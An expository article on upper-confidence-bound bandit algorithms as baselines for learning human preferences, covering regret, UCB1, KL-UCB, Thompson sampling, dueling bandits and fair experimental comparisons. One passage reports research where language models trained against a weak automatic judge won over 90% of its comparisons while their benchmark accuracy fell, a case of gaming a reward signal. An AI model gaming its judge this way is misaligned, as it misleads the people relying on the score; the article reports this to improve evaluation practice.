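# Upper-confidence-bound bandit algorithms as baselines for learning human preferences

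## Learning preferences by asking, and what a baseline is for

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options of uncertain value. At each step it picks the option whose value could plausibly be highest given the observations so far, so it tries both good options and little-known ones. UCB algorithms were developed for the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. A system that learns what a person likes by showing them things and recording their responses faces much the same problem. Researchers who design methods for learning preferences this way often use a UCB algorithm as a baseline, an established method that a new one should beat before anyone has reason to adopt it.

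### The loop

The system shows a person an item or a pair of items, updates its estimates from the response, and uses them to choose what to show next. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built such a loop for real people in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and showed them comics from five series: a conservative political strip, a liberal one, a family strip, an office strip and a gag strip. Participants scored each comic from 1 to 9. For those assigned to a bandit algorithm, the algorithm then picked the series for the next comic. The researchers chose comics because people read them quickly and seldom have strong feelings about them beforehand.

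In bandit terms, each series is an arm and each score is a reward. The standard theory assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward for a given person and that individual scores vary randomly around that average. The query budget is the number of questions the system may ask the person.

Regret is the total value lost, over all rounds so far, by not always choosing the best arm. Write M for the average reward of the best arm and m₁, m₂, … for the averages of the arms that the system showed in rounds 1, 2 and so on. Then

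regret after n rounds = (M − m₁) + (M − m₂) + … + (M − mₙ).

Simple regret depends only on the system's final recommendation, not on what it showed along the way. It equals M − r, where r is the average reward of the recommended arm. Suppose a reader's true average is 7 for the office strip and 5 for the family strip, and the system shows six office comics and four family comics. The system's regret is 4 × 2 = 8. Its simple regret is 0 if it then recommends the office strip and 2 if it recommends the family strip.

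Many systems ask for a comparison in place of a score, because people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either. Turning such answers into values takes a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each item a hidden value and makes the chance of preferring one item a logistic function of the difference between the two values:

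P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))),

where a and b are the hidden values of A and B. If a = 2 and b = 1, the person prefers A in about 73% of comparisons. Equal values give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to both values changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences. To learn the values, a system looks for the set of numbers under which the answers it received are most probable. The model also puts all items on one scale, and a person who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A does not fit it.

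### Three goals

The best next question for a system that learns preferences can depend on whether it aims to please the person while learning or to name the best item at the end. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial that correspond to these aims. A trial of treatments for a severe disease should keep regret low throughout, because each patient who receives a worse treatment is worse off for it. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream will sell only one of them and has little stake in which ones the testers use in the meantime, so it should minimize simple regret.

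The remaining goal is to learn the whole preference function, including how the person ranks items that nobody would recommend. This matters most for reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to predict how much people would like a language model's response. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give an example with three responses to one prompt, where a reward model can identify the best response and still put the other two in the wrong order. Its error is zero on a measure based only on the chosen response, but training the language model also uses the reward model's scores for mediocre responses.

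An invented example shows how the goals differ. A system can ask a reader of comics one more question, and the answer will reveal exactly what one strip is worth to that reader. The system already knows that the office strip is worth 7. The family strip is equally likely to be worth 5 or 8, and the political strip is equally likely to be worth 1 or 6. The table gives the expected result of asking about each strip. The last column is the sum of the expected squared errors of the three estimates after the reader answers.

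| Series shown | Reader's expected score now | Expected value of the final recommendation | Expected squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.50 |
| Family | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Political | 3.5 | 7.0 | 2.25 |

The system should show the office strip if the goal is to please the reader now. If the goal is to identify the best strip, it should ask about the family strip, since half the time the answer will be 8 and the recommendation will change. If the goal is to estimate the value of every strip, it should ask about the political strip, because that value is the most uncertain and asking about it reduces the total error most. The political strip can never be the best, since even the higher of its two possible values is below 7.

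The best choice also depends on the number of rounds left. With two rounds left, a system designed to please the reader does equally well by showing the office strip twice (7 + 7 = 14) or by trying the family strip first and then showing whichever is better (6.5 + 7.5 = 14). With three rounds left, trying the family strip first is better, 21.5 against 21. So over a longer session, pleasing the reader requires some of the same exploration as identifying the best item, though it never requires asking about the political strip.

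One might hope that an algorithm with low regret would also end up with low simple regret, since it spends most of its time on the best arm. Up to a point it does, but Bubeck and colleagues prove a limit. Take three or more arms with yes-or-no rewards and different success rates, and an algorithm whose regret after n rounds stays below a constant times some function f(n). Then for at least one ordering of the arms its expected simple regret is no smaller than

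(Δ/2) × exp(−D × f(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The tighter the guarantee on regret, the higher this floor. Good UCB algorithms hold regret to the order of the logarithm of n, and putting ln n into the formula gives a simple regret that shrinks no faster than a power of n. If the system instead shows every arm equally often, simple regret shrinks exponentially. The reason is how seldom a low-regret algorithm returns to the arms that look worse: about ln n times in n rounds, which leaves a lasting chance that one of them was unlucky early on. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, draws the conclusion that simple regret calls for different algorithms.

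This theorem concerns large n, and people do not answer thousands of questions. Bubeck and colleagues show, by theory and by simulation, that algorithms designed for low regret can recommend better arms than equal sampling when the number of rounds is small or moderate. As a made-up example, suppose a low-regret algorithm's simple regret falls as 1/n and equal sampling's falls as exp(−0.1n). After 10 questions, the low-regret algorithm has the lower simple regret, 0.10 compared with 0.37. The curves cross near question 36, and after 100 questions equal sampling is ahead, with 0.00005 compared with 0.01. The theorem is therefore no reason to dismiss UCB as a way of finding one person's favorite in a short interview.

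UCB is a weaker baseline when the aim is to learn the value of every arm. *Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits* (2026) combines reward and accuracy in one objective, with a weight that the designer sets, and finds that a simple extension of UCB does not perform well on it. ForcingBalance, an algorithm made for this objective, does perform well, and its guarantees match the known rates for pursuing either reward or accuracy alone. An algorithm can therefore pursue both, but the designer has to build the concern for accuracy into it.

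Learning the whole function also means different things to different users. A system might need accurate values, or only need to predict the winner of every pair. Zhao and Jun illustrate the second case with four pairs of responses and, for each pair, a range of plausible values for the difference between the two. One pair has a wide range that lies entirely above zero, so its winner is already clear. Another has a narrower range that includes zero, so the next question should go to that pair, even though the first is more uncertain in the ordinary sense. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) goes further and lets the user define what it means for a learned reward to behave like the true one, then selects questions by that definition.

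### What a baseline does

Methods for choosing questions, even bad ones, nearly always improve with more questions. If a system predicts 80% of a person's choices after asking twenty questions selected by a new method, we can tell little about how much the method helped until we also test the system with twenty questions picked at random. If the random questions yield 78%, most of the success came from the model and the data.

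In practice, choosing comparisons strategically can be very little better than choosing them at random. According to Stanford's course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, strategic choice could cut annotation costs by 80%. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one strategic method against random choice while training small language models on comparisons between the models' own answers. They kept the prompts, the starting model and the number of labeled pairs the same. The strategic method brought little or no gain in how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle of selection and training took about twenty times as long. It did prevent some training runs of one fragile model from collapsing. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and used other models instead of human judges.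 Their result therefore does not refute the course text's claim in general, but it is a strong reason to include random choice in any such experiment.

Five baselines turn up most often, and the comics example shows how they differ.

- Random choice gives every arm the same chance, so it would ask about each of the three series a third of the time.
- Greedy choice takes the arm with the highest estimate so far, here the office strip, and would never discover that the family strip might be worth 8.
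- Epsilon-greedy makes the greedy choice most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε; at ε = 0.1 it would show the office strip in about 93% of cases.
- Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of values at random from current beliefs and takes the arm that is best in that draw, which would be the family strip half the time and the office strip otherwise.
- UCB adds to each estimate a bonus that is larger the less the system has tried the arm, and takes the highest total; if the top of each range serves as that total, it would choose the family strip, at 8.

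The question UCB selects is therefore right for identifying the best series, but wrong for pleasing a reader who is about to leave or for learning all three values. An experimenter could report UCB as a strong or a weak baseline by changing only how performance is scored.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison with a baseline is fair when both methods receive the same kind of feedback, have the same query budget and get equal tuning, and when the score matches the goal the baseline was designed for.

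Feedback comes first because its forms carry very different amounts of information. A score from 1 to 9 allows nine possible answers, while a comparison allows two. If a new method learns from scores and the baseline learns only from comparisons, the experiment measures the value of scores. Giving comparisons to the new method and scores to the baseline can also mislead, because people may compare more reliably than they score, which would give the new method cleaner data.

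Giving methods an equal query budget requires deciding what to count. Twenty comparisons between comics can require reading forty comics, while twenty scores require reading twenty. When patience or expert time is scarce, minutes may be a better unit than questions. The budget should also include any questions a method uses to get started, and any earlier data from other people that only one of the methods has seen.

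Tuning is the easiest condition to break without noticing. A UCB algorithm has an exploration constant that scales its bonus, and the usual bonus assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If an experimenter uses scores from 1 to 9 without rescaling them, the bonus is an eighth of its intended size relative to the range of rewards, and the algorithm becomes nearly greedy. The right settings also depend on session length. In long runs, the ε of epsilon-greedy would normally shrink over time, but Liu and colleagues held it at 0.1 because their participants saw comics for only a short while. Stanford credits Thompson sampling with needing no tuning parameter, though someone still has to choose its prior beliefs. If researchers tune their own method over many trial runs but take the baseline's settings from a textbook, part of the reported advantage comes from the tuning.

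The comparison also depends on the score. In their survey of bandits that learn from comparisons, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out that the regret from a question depends on which arms it shows, whereas an experiment that only counts questions treats them all equally. A UCB baseline built for low regret avoids poor arms, so it will do badly if it is scored on how well it ranks them. That result may be useful, for instance as a warning to someone who planned to use UCB for that job, but it isn't evidence that the new method explores better. The score must also track what people care about. When Oh and colleagues trained models against a weak automatic judge, the models often won more than 90% of that judge's comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten points. On win rate alone,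 those runs would have counted as successes.

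## 1985 to 2013: upper confidence bounds for numerical ratings

The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes a rule that Robbins proposed in 1952 for the bandit problem with two arms. The player chooses the arm with the higher average so far, except in a sparse set of rounds fixed in advance, when the player tries the arm with fewer trials. In the long run, the average reward per round approaches that of the better arm. The rule doesn't specify how sparse the forced rounds should be. Too many waste rewards, and too few leave early mistakes uncorrected. The right number depends on the difference between the arms' mean rewards, which the player doesn't know at the start.

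### The least regret possible

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how often a good algorithm has to try a worse arm. The application they thought most worthwhile was a clinical trial of several treatments. Their answer is about ln n / I times in n rounds, where I measures how easily rewards from the worse arm can be told apart from rewards from the best one. For yes-or-no rewards, with success rate p for the worse arm and q for the best,

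I = d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each trial of a worse arm adds the gap Δ between its average and the best arm's to the regret, so regret must grow at least as fast as the sum of Δ ln n / I over the worse arms.

The argument compares two possible worlds. In the first, a reader likes 90% of office strips and 80% of family strips. The second is the same, except that the reader likes slightly more than 90% of family strips. An algorithm that gives up on family strips is right in the first world but loses a little in every remaining round in the second. Only the reader's responses to family strips can distinguish the two worlds, and in the first world each response adds on average d(0.8, 0.9) ≈ 0.044 to the logarithm of the odds in favor of that world. Giving up wrongly causes a loss proportional to n, the number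 of rounds, so the probability of doing so can be no more than about 1/n. The algorithm therefore needs odds of about n to 1 before it gives up, which takes ln n / 0.044, or 22.5 ln n, responses. This is about 207 family strips in 10,000 rounds and only 52 more in 100,000.

Lai and Robbins prove the bound only for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of n, whatever the arms are worth. This condition is needed because an algorithm that always shows office strips has no regret with readers who prefer them. The bound also describes very large n, and regret in a short session can fall below it. In *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, Garivier and Cappé (2011) simulated two arms with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8. Over runs of up to 20,000 rounds, their algorithm showed the worse arm significantly less often than the formula predicts.

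Lai and Robbins also constructed an algorithm that attains this rate using upper confidence bounds. In each round, the leader is the arm with the highest average among those tried in at least a fixed fraction of rounds. The arms take turns as challenger. The algorithm computes an upper confidence bound for the challenger, which is a value that the arm's true average is unlikely to exceed. If this bound is at least as high as the leader's average, the algorithm tries the challenger, and otherwise it tries the leader. While an arm goes untried, its bound never falls, and it eventually rises far enough for the algorithm to try the arm again.

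To use this method, a designer has to know what family of distributions the rewards come from. The bound is also generally hard to compute because it depends on the whole sequence of an arm's rewards, as *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) points out. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987) proposed simpler rules that did well in simulations of moderate length. In 1995 R. Agrawal introduced bounds that need only an arm's total reward and the number of times the player has tried it. Cesa-Bianchi's lecture slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, credit Agrawal with the formula that became standard.

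### UCB1

Auer and colleagues called their version of Agrawal's algorithm UCB1. It shows every arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest index, where

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / s).

Here t is the number of rounds so far and s is the number of times the algorithm has shown that arm. The second term is the bonus, which grows slowly while the algorithm shows other arms.

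The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If s rewards all lie between 0 and 1, the inequality limits the chance that their average falls short of the true average by a or more to exp(−2sa²). UCB1 sets this limit to t⁻⁴, which after 20 rounds is 1 in 160,000. Setting exp(−2sa²) equal to t⁻⁴ gives 2sa² = 4 ln t, so the bonus is a = √(2 ln t / s). For a given number of trials, an arm's true average exceeds its index with probability at most t⁻⁴.

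The same inequality shows why UCB1 seldom returns to a worse arm. M is again the best arm's true average, and the worse arm's is M − Δ. As long as both observed averages are within their bonuses of the true averages, the best arm's index is at least M, and the worse arm's is at most M − Δ plus twice its bonus. UCB1 can then choose the worse arm only if twice that bonus, 2√(2 ln n / s), is at least Δ. It falls to Δ when s reaches 8 ln n / Δ². After that many trials of the worse arm, UCB1 chooses it only if one of the observed averages differs from its true average by more than its bonus.

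To bound how often this happens, Auer and colleagues add up the chances over all rounds and over every possible number of trials of the two arms. At round t there are fewer than t² combinations, each with a chance of at most 2t⁻⁴, and the total over all rounds is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. This is why they chose a probability as small as t⁻⁴. The expected number of trials of the worse arm in n rounds is therefore at most

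8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3,

and multiplying by Δ gives a regret of about 8 ln n / Δ for each worse arm.

Unlike the 1985 result, this guarantee holds after any number of rounds and for any rewards between 0 and 1, but its constant is larger. Lai and Robbins's rate for such rewards is at most ln n / (2Δ²) trials, a sixteenth of UCB1's leading term. Auer and colleagues came arbitrarily close to the constant 1/(2Δ²) with a more complicated algorithm, UCB2, which shows the chosen arm for longer and longer stretches before choosing again.

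### UCB1 after 20 ratings

Suppose a reader has rated 20 comics from three series, and the system has rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Series | Ratings | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| B | 5 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| C | 3 | 0.30 | 1.41 | 1.71 |

UCB1 next shows series C, which the reader has liked least. Every index is above 1, although no series can have a true average above 1. At this stage, the bonus for any series with fewer than six ratings is larger than the whole rating scale, so how often a series has been rated affects the choice more than how highly it was rated.

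Over a long run, showing C is sensible because three ratings are weak evidence. If C's true average were 0.75, Hoeffding's inequality would still allow up to a 30% chance that three ratings would average 0.30 or less. C would then average 0.05 more than A per comic, and an algorithm that abandoned it would lose 500 over 10,000 rounds. If the averages in the table are accurate, each showing of C lowers the expected rating by only 0.4. With ten ratings left, the reader could gain at most 0.5 from finding out that C is better by 0.05, and a single extra rating would hardly settle whether it is.

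The losses also add up. If each new rating equals the series' average so far, UCB1 shows C, B, B, C, B, B, B and C before it returns to A. The reader's ratings for those eight comics total 1.7 less than the 5.6 that A would have provided, a loss of 30%. On the original scale from 1 to 9, the difference is almost 14 points.

The regret bound is uninformative for sessions this short. For two series with a gap of 0.2 and a session of 50 ratings, the leading term of the bound is 8 ln 50 / 0.2, or about 156. But an algorithm that showed the worse series all 50 times would have a regret of only 50 × 0.2 = 10. With this gap, the bound doesn't fall below the worst possible regret until about 1,460 ratings. UCB1 may still do well with 50 ratings, but that has to be tested by experiment.

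### The exploration constant

Most users of UCB change the size of the bonus through the exploration constant α:

index = average + α √(2 ln t / s).

UCB1 has α = 1, and α = 0 gives greedy choice. With the 20 ratings above, the algorithm shows C if α is greater than 0.94, B if it is between 0.26 and 0.94, and A if it is lower. A modest change in α can therefore change the next question.

Garivier and Cappé proved that half of UCB1's bonus is enough, apart from a correction that grows extremely slowly. This reduces the leading term for the number of trials from 8 ln n / Δ² to ln n / (2Δ²). For 50 ratings and a gap of 0.2, the leading term of regret becomes 9.8, barely below the maximum possible loss of 10, before counting the proof's other terms.

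Even in the improved analysis, the proof replaces ln t in the bonus with ln t + 3 ln(ln t), but Garivier and Cappé recommend leaving out the added term in practice. They could also have proved similar results with 1.1 ln t, which overtakes ln t + 3 ln(ln t) only when t exceeds 2 × 10⁵¹. The constants in such proofs should therefore not be taken as recommended settings for a session with a person.

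Simulations give more practical guidance. Auer and colleagues tested several algorithms on seven sets of arms with yes-or-no rewards, in 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. They first searched for good settings and found that if the constant is too small, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the algorithm can stay with a worse arm. Regret grows only logarithmically when the constant is too large, though at a high rate. Over 100,000 rounds, it is therefore safer to err towards a larger constant. A smaller one will often be better in a session of 50 ratings, where staying with a slightly worse series loses little and exploring takes up much of the session.

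The constant can also depend on the data. UCB1-Tuned, another algorithm from the same paper, estimates how much each arm's rewards vary and gives a smaller bonus to arms with steady rewards. Its bonus is never more than about 35% of UCB1's. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all the experiments, though Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it. An epsilon-greedy algorithm with a shrinking ε did better still in most cases if they tuned it separately for each set of arms, but its performance dropped quickly without that tuning.

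Garivier and Cappé later looked at the spread of UCB1-Tuned's results as well as the average, and found that it did well in most runs but in a few settled on the wrong arm for a very long time. They used 50,000 runs per experiment and report that using 1,000 or fewer made risky algorithms of this kind look better than they were.

### KL-UCB

Hoeffding's inequality allows the same margin of error whatever the average is. This is wasteful for yes-or-no rewards, which vary less when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If a reader has liked 19 of 20 strips, a true rate of 50% is far less plausible than the inequality suggests. Garivier and Cappé's KL-UCB makes use of this. Its index for an arm is the largest value q between the arm's average and 1 for which

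s × d(average, q) ≤ ln t,

where d is the divergence from Lai and Robbins's bound. The algorithm asks how high the true average could be before the observed ratings became too improbable. A computer finds q by trying successive values, which takes a few steps.

With the same 20 ratings, KL-UCB's indices are 0.93 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.89 for C, so it shows B. All three values are possible averages, unlike UCB1's indices, and the differences between them are small.

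For yes-or-no rewards, KL-UCB's regret matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound, so no algorithm can have a better growth rate on every such problem. For any other rewards between 0 and 1, its guarantee is at least as good as UCB's. KL-UCB's advantage depends on the arms. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the number of trials of the worse arm grows as 22.5 ln n under KL-UCB's guarantee and as 50 ln n under UCB's best guarantee. In simulation, the advantage was smaller than this twofold difference. The advantage was larger in a test with ten arms whose success rates ran from 0.01 to 0.1, typical of clicks on advertisements.

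KL-UCB is less well suited to ratings because the divergence d describes rewards of 0 or 1, which vary as much as possible for a given average. Someone who rates comics from 1 to 9 will usually give many middle scores, so the ratings vary less and KL-UCB's margin is wider than necessary. Garivier and Cappé saw this effect in a test where rewards could take any value from 0 to 10 but were mostly low. KL-UCB did clearly worse than UCB1-Tuned, but a version with a divergence suited to those rewards caught up. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) adds a variant for rewards that take a finite number of values, which fits a nine-point scale. It also shows that ordinary UCB is KL-UCB with the divergence for normally distributed rewards. An experimenter who wants a strong baseline for ratings can therefore stay within the UCB family and change the divergence.

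### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, the main alternative to UCB, is older than all of these algorithms. William Thompson described it in 1933, but few researchers used it for most of the century. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes the designer's beliefs about each arm before any data, and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each reward. It then draws a possible average reward for each arm from the updated distribution and shows the arm with the highest draw. An arm's chance of being shown therefore equals the probability, under the current beliefs, that it is the best.

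Yes-or-no rewards make the calculation easy. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, beliefs about an arm's success rate after S likes and F dislikes follow a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. Suppose a reader liked 8 of 12 strips from A, 3 of 5 from B and 1 of 3 from C, which gives averages close to those in the table. Thompson sampling would show A with a probability of about 55%, B with 34% and C with 11%, while UCB1 would be certain to show C.

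*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, by Chapelle and Li, revived interest in the method in 2011. They first simulated 10 or 100 arms with yes-or-no rewards, where the best arm had a success rate of 0.5 and the others had either 0.4 or 0.48. Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB in every case. They made the comparison fairer to UCB by using a tighter confidence bound, after finding that the one from 2002 gave larger regret. They report no results for KL-UCB, which appeared the same year.

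They also tested delayed feedback. In a simulation of a million rounds with ten items, UCB's regret was 2.65 times that of Thompson sampling when each response arrived immediately. The ratio rose to 3.82 when responses arrived only every 1,000 rounds. UCB's indices hardly change without new data, so it keeps showing the same item until the next batch arrives, and losses accumulate if that item is poor. Thompson sampling makes a new random draw each round, which spreads its choices across items. The result was similar on data from over 34 million randomized displays of news articles on Yahoo's front page. UCB did well with a 10-minute delay but fell significantly behind with a delay of an hour.

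A third test used real advertisements and web pages with simulated clicks, and a version of UCB that uses features. Regret was 3.72% for the best setting of Thompson sampling, 4.14% for the best setting of UCB, 5.00% for greedy choice and 31.95% for random choice. Most of the improvement over random choice thus came from estimating click rates well, and only a little from deliberate exploration.

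Chapelle and Li also found that Thompson sampling benefits from an adjustment like the one the exploration constant provides. When they narrowed the distributions it draws from, average regret often fell, but a few runs had very high regret. So only the standard form of Thompson sampling has no parameter to tune.

Soon afterwards, Agrawal and Goyal (2011) proved for the first time that Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret. Their bound for two arms contains a term proportional to 1/Δ³. For a gap Δ of 0.2, 1/Δ³ is 125 before any constant, so the bound is no more informative about 50 ratings than the bound for UCB1. The experiments aren't informative about so few ratings either. Chapelle and Li's first simulation updated its estimates only every 100 rounds, and many sessions with a person would be over by the first update.

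### UCB as the default, and its costs with human ratings

By 2011, a researcher who needed a bandit baseline had good reasons to choose UCB. It requires no prior, has one setting, comes with a proof, and makes the same choices given the same data, apart from ties. Chapelle and Li thought the lack of a comparable proof might explain why Thompson sampling was unpopular, and argued that Thompson sampling should be a standard baseline too. Each of UCB's advantages has a drawback when the rewards are a person's ratings.

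UCB1 has no prior, so it starts with each new reader without using anything learned from earlier ones. It has to show each arm once before it uses its formula. This takes five ratings with five series, but with 50 separate items and a limit of 20 queries, the session ends before UCB1 makes an informed choice. Thompson sampling can start from what earlier readers liked, though a wrong prior can make its choices worse. Chapelle and Li tested one mismatched prior, under which all success rates were equally likely, when the best arm's rate was 0.1 and the others' were 0.08. Thompson sampling still did better than UCB.

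People use rating scales differently, so a single bonus setting doesn't suit everybody. If a reader gives only scores from 5 to 8 on a scale from 1 to 9, the ratings cover three eighths of the range, and the standard bonus is almost three times too large for that reader. UCB1 will then keep exploring long after the reader's favorite is clear. A smaller constant would help this reader but might make UCB1 settle on the wrong series for someone who uses the whole scale. Papers also use the name "UCB" for algorithms with bonuses of different sizes. Auer and colleagues' bonus is twice as large as the one Garivier and Cappé used in their simulations, so two papers that both report beating UCB may have compared against different algorithms.

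UCB's deterministic choices make an experiment easy to repeat and debug. They do little harm in a session with one person who answers immediately. But if many people use the system at once and it updates its estimates every hour, all of them may see the same poor item until the next update. The logs are also less useful for testing other algorithms, because they contain no responses to items that UCB would not have shown in the same situation. Chapelle and Li could test new algorithms on old Yahoo data because the site had chosen the articles at random.

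The proof assumes that an arm's average stays fixed. Auer and colleagues don't require rewards to be independent, either across arms or over time, as long as an arm's expected next reward is always the same. A reader who tires of office strips after seeing ten in a row breaks this condition, and UCB1 makes such a run more likely because it shows a series more often when it scores well. Auer and colleagues left changing averages as an open problem, and researchers later tested the fixed-average assumption on people.

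The guarantee also concerns an average over many runs, and when an algorithm learns one person's tastes, each run is a person. According to Garivier and Cappé, most runs have little regret, but in a few the best arm scores badly at the start and the algorithm rarely tries it again for a very long time. Average regret can therefore be low even if a few readers saw the wrong series for most of the session, so experimenters should report how losses are distributed across participants as well as the mean.

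## 2009 to 2016: from ratings to comparisons

Search engines seldom get ratings from their users, but they do get clicks. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third has shown a preference among the three. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) treats such behavior as evidence that one option is better than another, but not as a reliable measure of how good either is. In 2009, Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced the dueling bandit problem, which uses this kind of evidence. In each round, the system shows two arms and learns only which one the user preferred.

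The arms were ranking functions, formulas a search engine uses to order pages. To compare two of them, the engine merges their results into one list and counts the clicks on each function's pages. Yue and Joachims allowed a continuous range of functions. Their algorithm compares the current function with a slightly altered one and moves towards the altered one if it wins. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that its regret after T rounds is at most of order T^(3/4), a much faster rate of growth than UCB's logarithmic regret. Most later work, and everything below, concerns a fixed number K of arms.

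### The preference matrix and the regret of a pair

The preference matrix lists the probability p(i, j) that the user prefers arm i to arm j, for every pair of arms. The usual theory assumes that these probabilities stay fixed and that display order has no effect, so p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1, and each arm has a ½ chance of winning against itself. Here is an invented matrix for three arms, with each arm's average chance of winning against the other two.

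| | against A | against B | against C | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

One arm beats another if it wins more than half of their direct comparisons. Suppose that, of three arms, A beats both B and C, but B has the highest average chance of winning a comparison against the others. A is then the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. Ratings give only one sense in which an arm can be best, but comparisons give at least these two, and an algorithm's designer has to choose between them.

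Most of the literature chooses the Condorcet winner and measures regret against it. If Δ(k) is the Condorcet winner's chance of beating arm k, minus ½, then showing arms i and j costs

(Δ(i) + Δ(j)) / 2.

In the example, showing B and C incurs a regret of 0.05, showing A and C incurs 0.025, and showing A against itself incurs none. A system can avoid regret only by showing the best arm on both sides, which in practice means showing it alone and learning nothing from the user's response. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe strong regret, the larger of the two gaps, and weak regret, the smaller. Weak regret suits a reader who gets two comics and needs to enjoy only one of them.

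All of these regrets are in units of probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an item whose hidden value is 3 below the best has a gap of 0.45, and an item 6 below has a gap of just under 0.50. Showing someone a terrible item therefore adds hardly more regret than showing a poor one, so regret from comparisons is not interchangeable with regret from ratings.

### Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and SAVAGE

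The first algorithms for K arms explored until they had found a probable best arm and then showed only that arm. They required the number of rounds T in advance, because they set the permitted chance of a wrong choice to 1/T. A wrong choice adds less than 1 to the regret in each remaining round, so this risk adds less than T × 1/T = 1 to the expected regret.

Interleaved Filter, by Yue, Joachims and two colleagues, takes one arm as a reference and compares it with each of the others in turn. It drops any arm that the reference clearly beats. If an arm clearly beats the reference, it drops the reference and uses the winning arm as the new one.

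Beat the Mean, which Yue and Joachims published in 2011, takes the arm with the fewest comparisons so far and pairs it with a random opponent from the arms not yet eliminated. It eliminates an arm when that arm's overall win rate is significantly below another's.

Tanguy Urvoy and three co-authors introduced SAVAGE in 2013. Its Condorcet version compares random pairs of arms until one arm has beaten another by a wide margin, then drops the loser and continues.

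These algorithms differ in what they assume about the user. Interleaved Filter assumes that the arms have a consistent order and that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. The second assumption fails in a matrix that Yue and Joachims estimated from a working search engine with six ranking functions, and that Ailon and colleagues reproduce. The best function beat the second best in 55% of comparisons, and the second best beat the fourth in 56%, but the best beat the fourth in only 54%.

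Beat the Mean can handle such cases, but the designer has to set a number γ that specifies how bad they can be. A value of γ = 1 means the rule holds exactly. The search engine's matrix needs γ = 1.5, and the invented example needs γ = 9 because B's margin over C is nine times A's. The regret bound grows with γ⁷. If the designer sets γ too low, the algorithm can settle on the Borda winner by mistake. The Condorcet version of SAVAGE assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, so the designer doesn't have to set γ, but its bound grows with K² because it may have to examine every pair.

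### What plain UCB finds

An experimenter could also use UCB unchanged by having it choose one arm per round and comparing that arm with a random opponent. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is an ordinary bandit problem in which an arm's average reward is its average chance of beating the others. In the example, B's average reward is 0.70 and A's is 0.55, so UCB settles on B, even though the user prefers A to B.

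The regret also never stops growing. Once UCB chooses B nearly every time, half of the opponents are A, which adds 0.025 per round, and half are C, which adds 0.05. The average is 0.0375 per round, or 375 over 10,000 rounds. Even if A were also the Borda winner, its random opponents would add 0.025 per round. Random opponents are therefore a poor choice for a system that has to please people while it learns. If only the final recommendation counts, this regret doesn't matter, but the Borda winner still has to be the right arm to recommend.

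Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two winners are always the same arm, because an item with a higher hidden value beats a lower-valued one more often than not and also does better against any third item. If A beats B in 55% of comparisons and B beats C in 95%, then under the model A must beat C in about 96%, not 55% as in the example. An experimenter who simulates users with this model will therefore never see plain UCB pick the wrong winner, even if the problem would appear with real users.

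Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues introduced Relative UCB in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2014). They argue for the Condorcet winner over the Borda winner because users prefer it when choosing between the two, which makes their results against other arms irrelevant. The Borda winner also depends on which other arms are in the set. Removing C would make A the Borda winner, even though preferences between A and B would not have changed.

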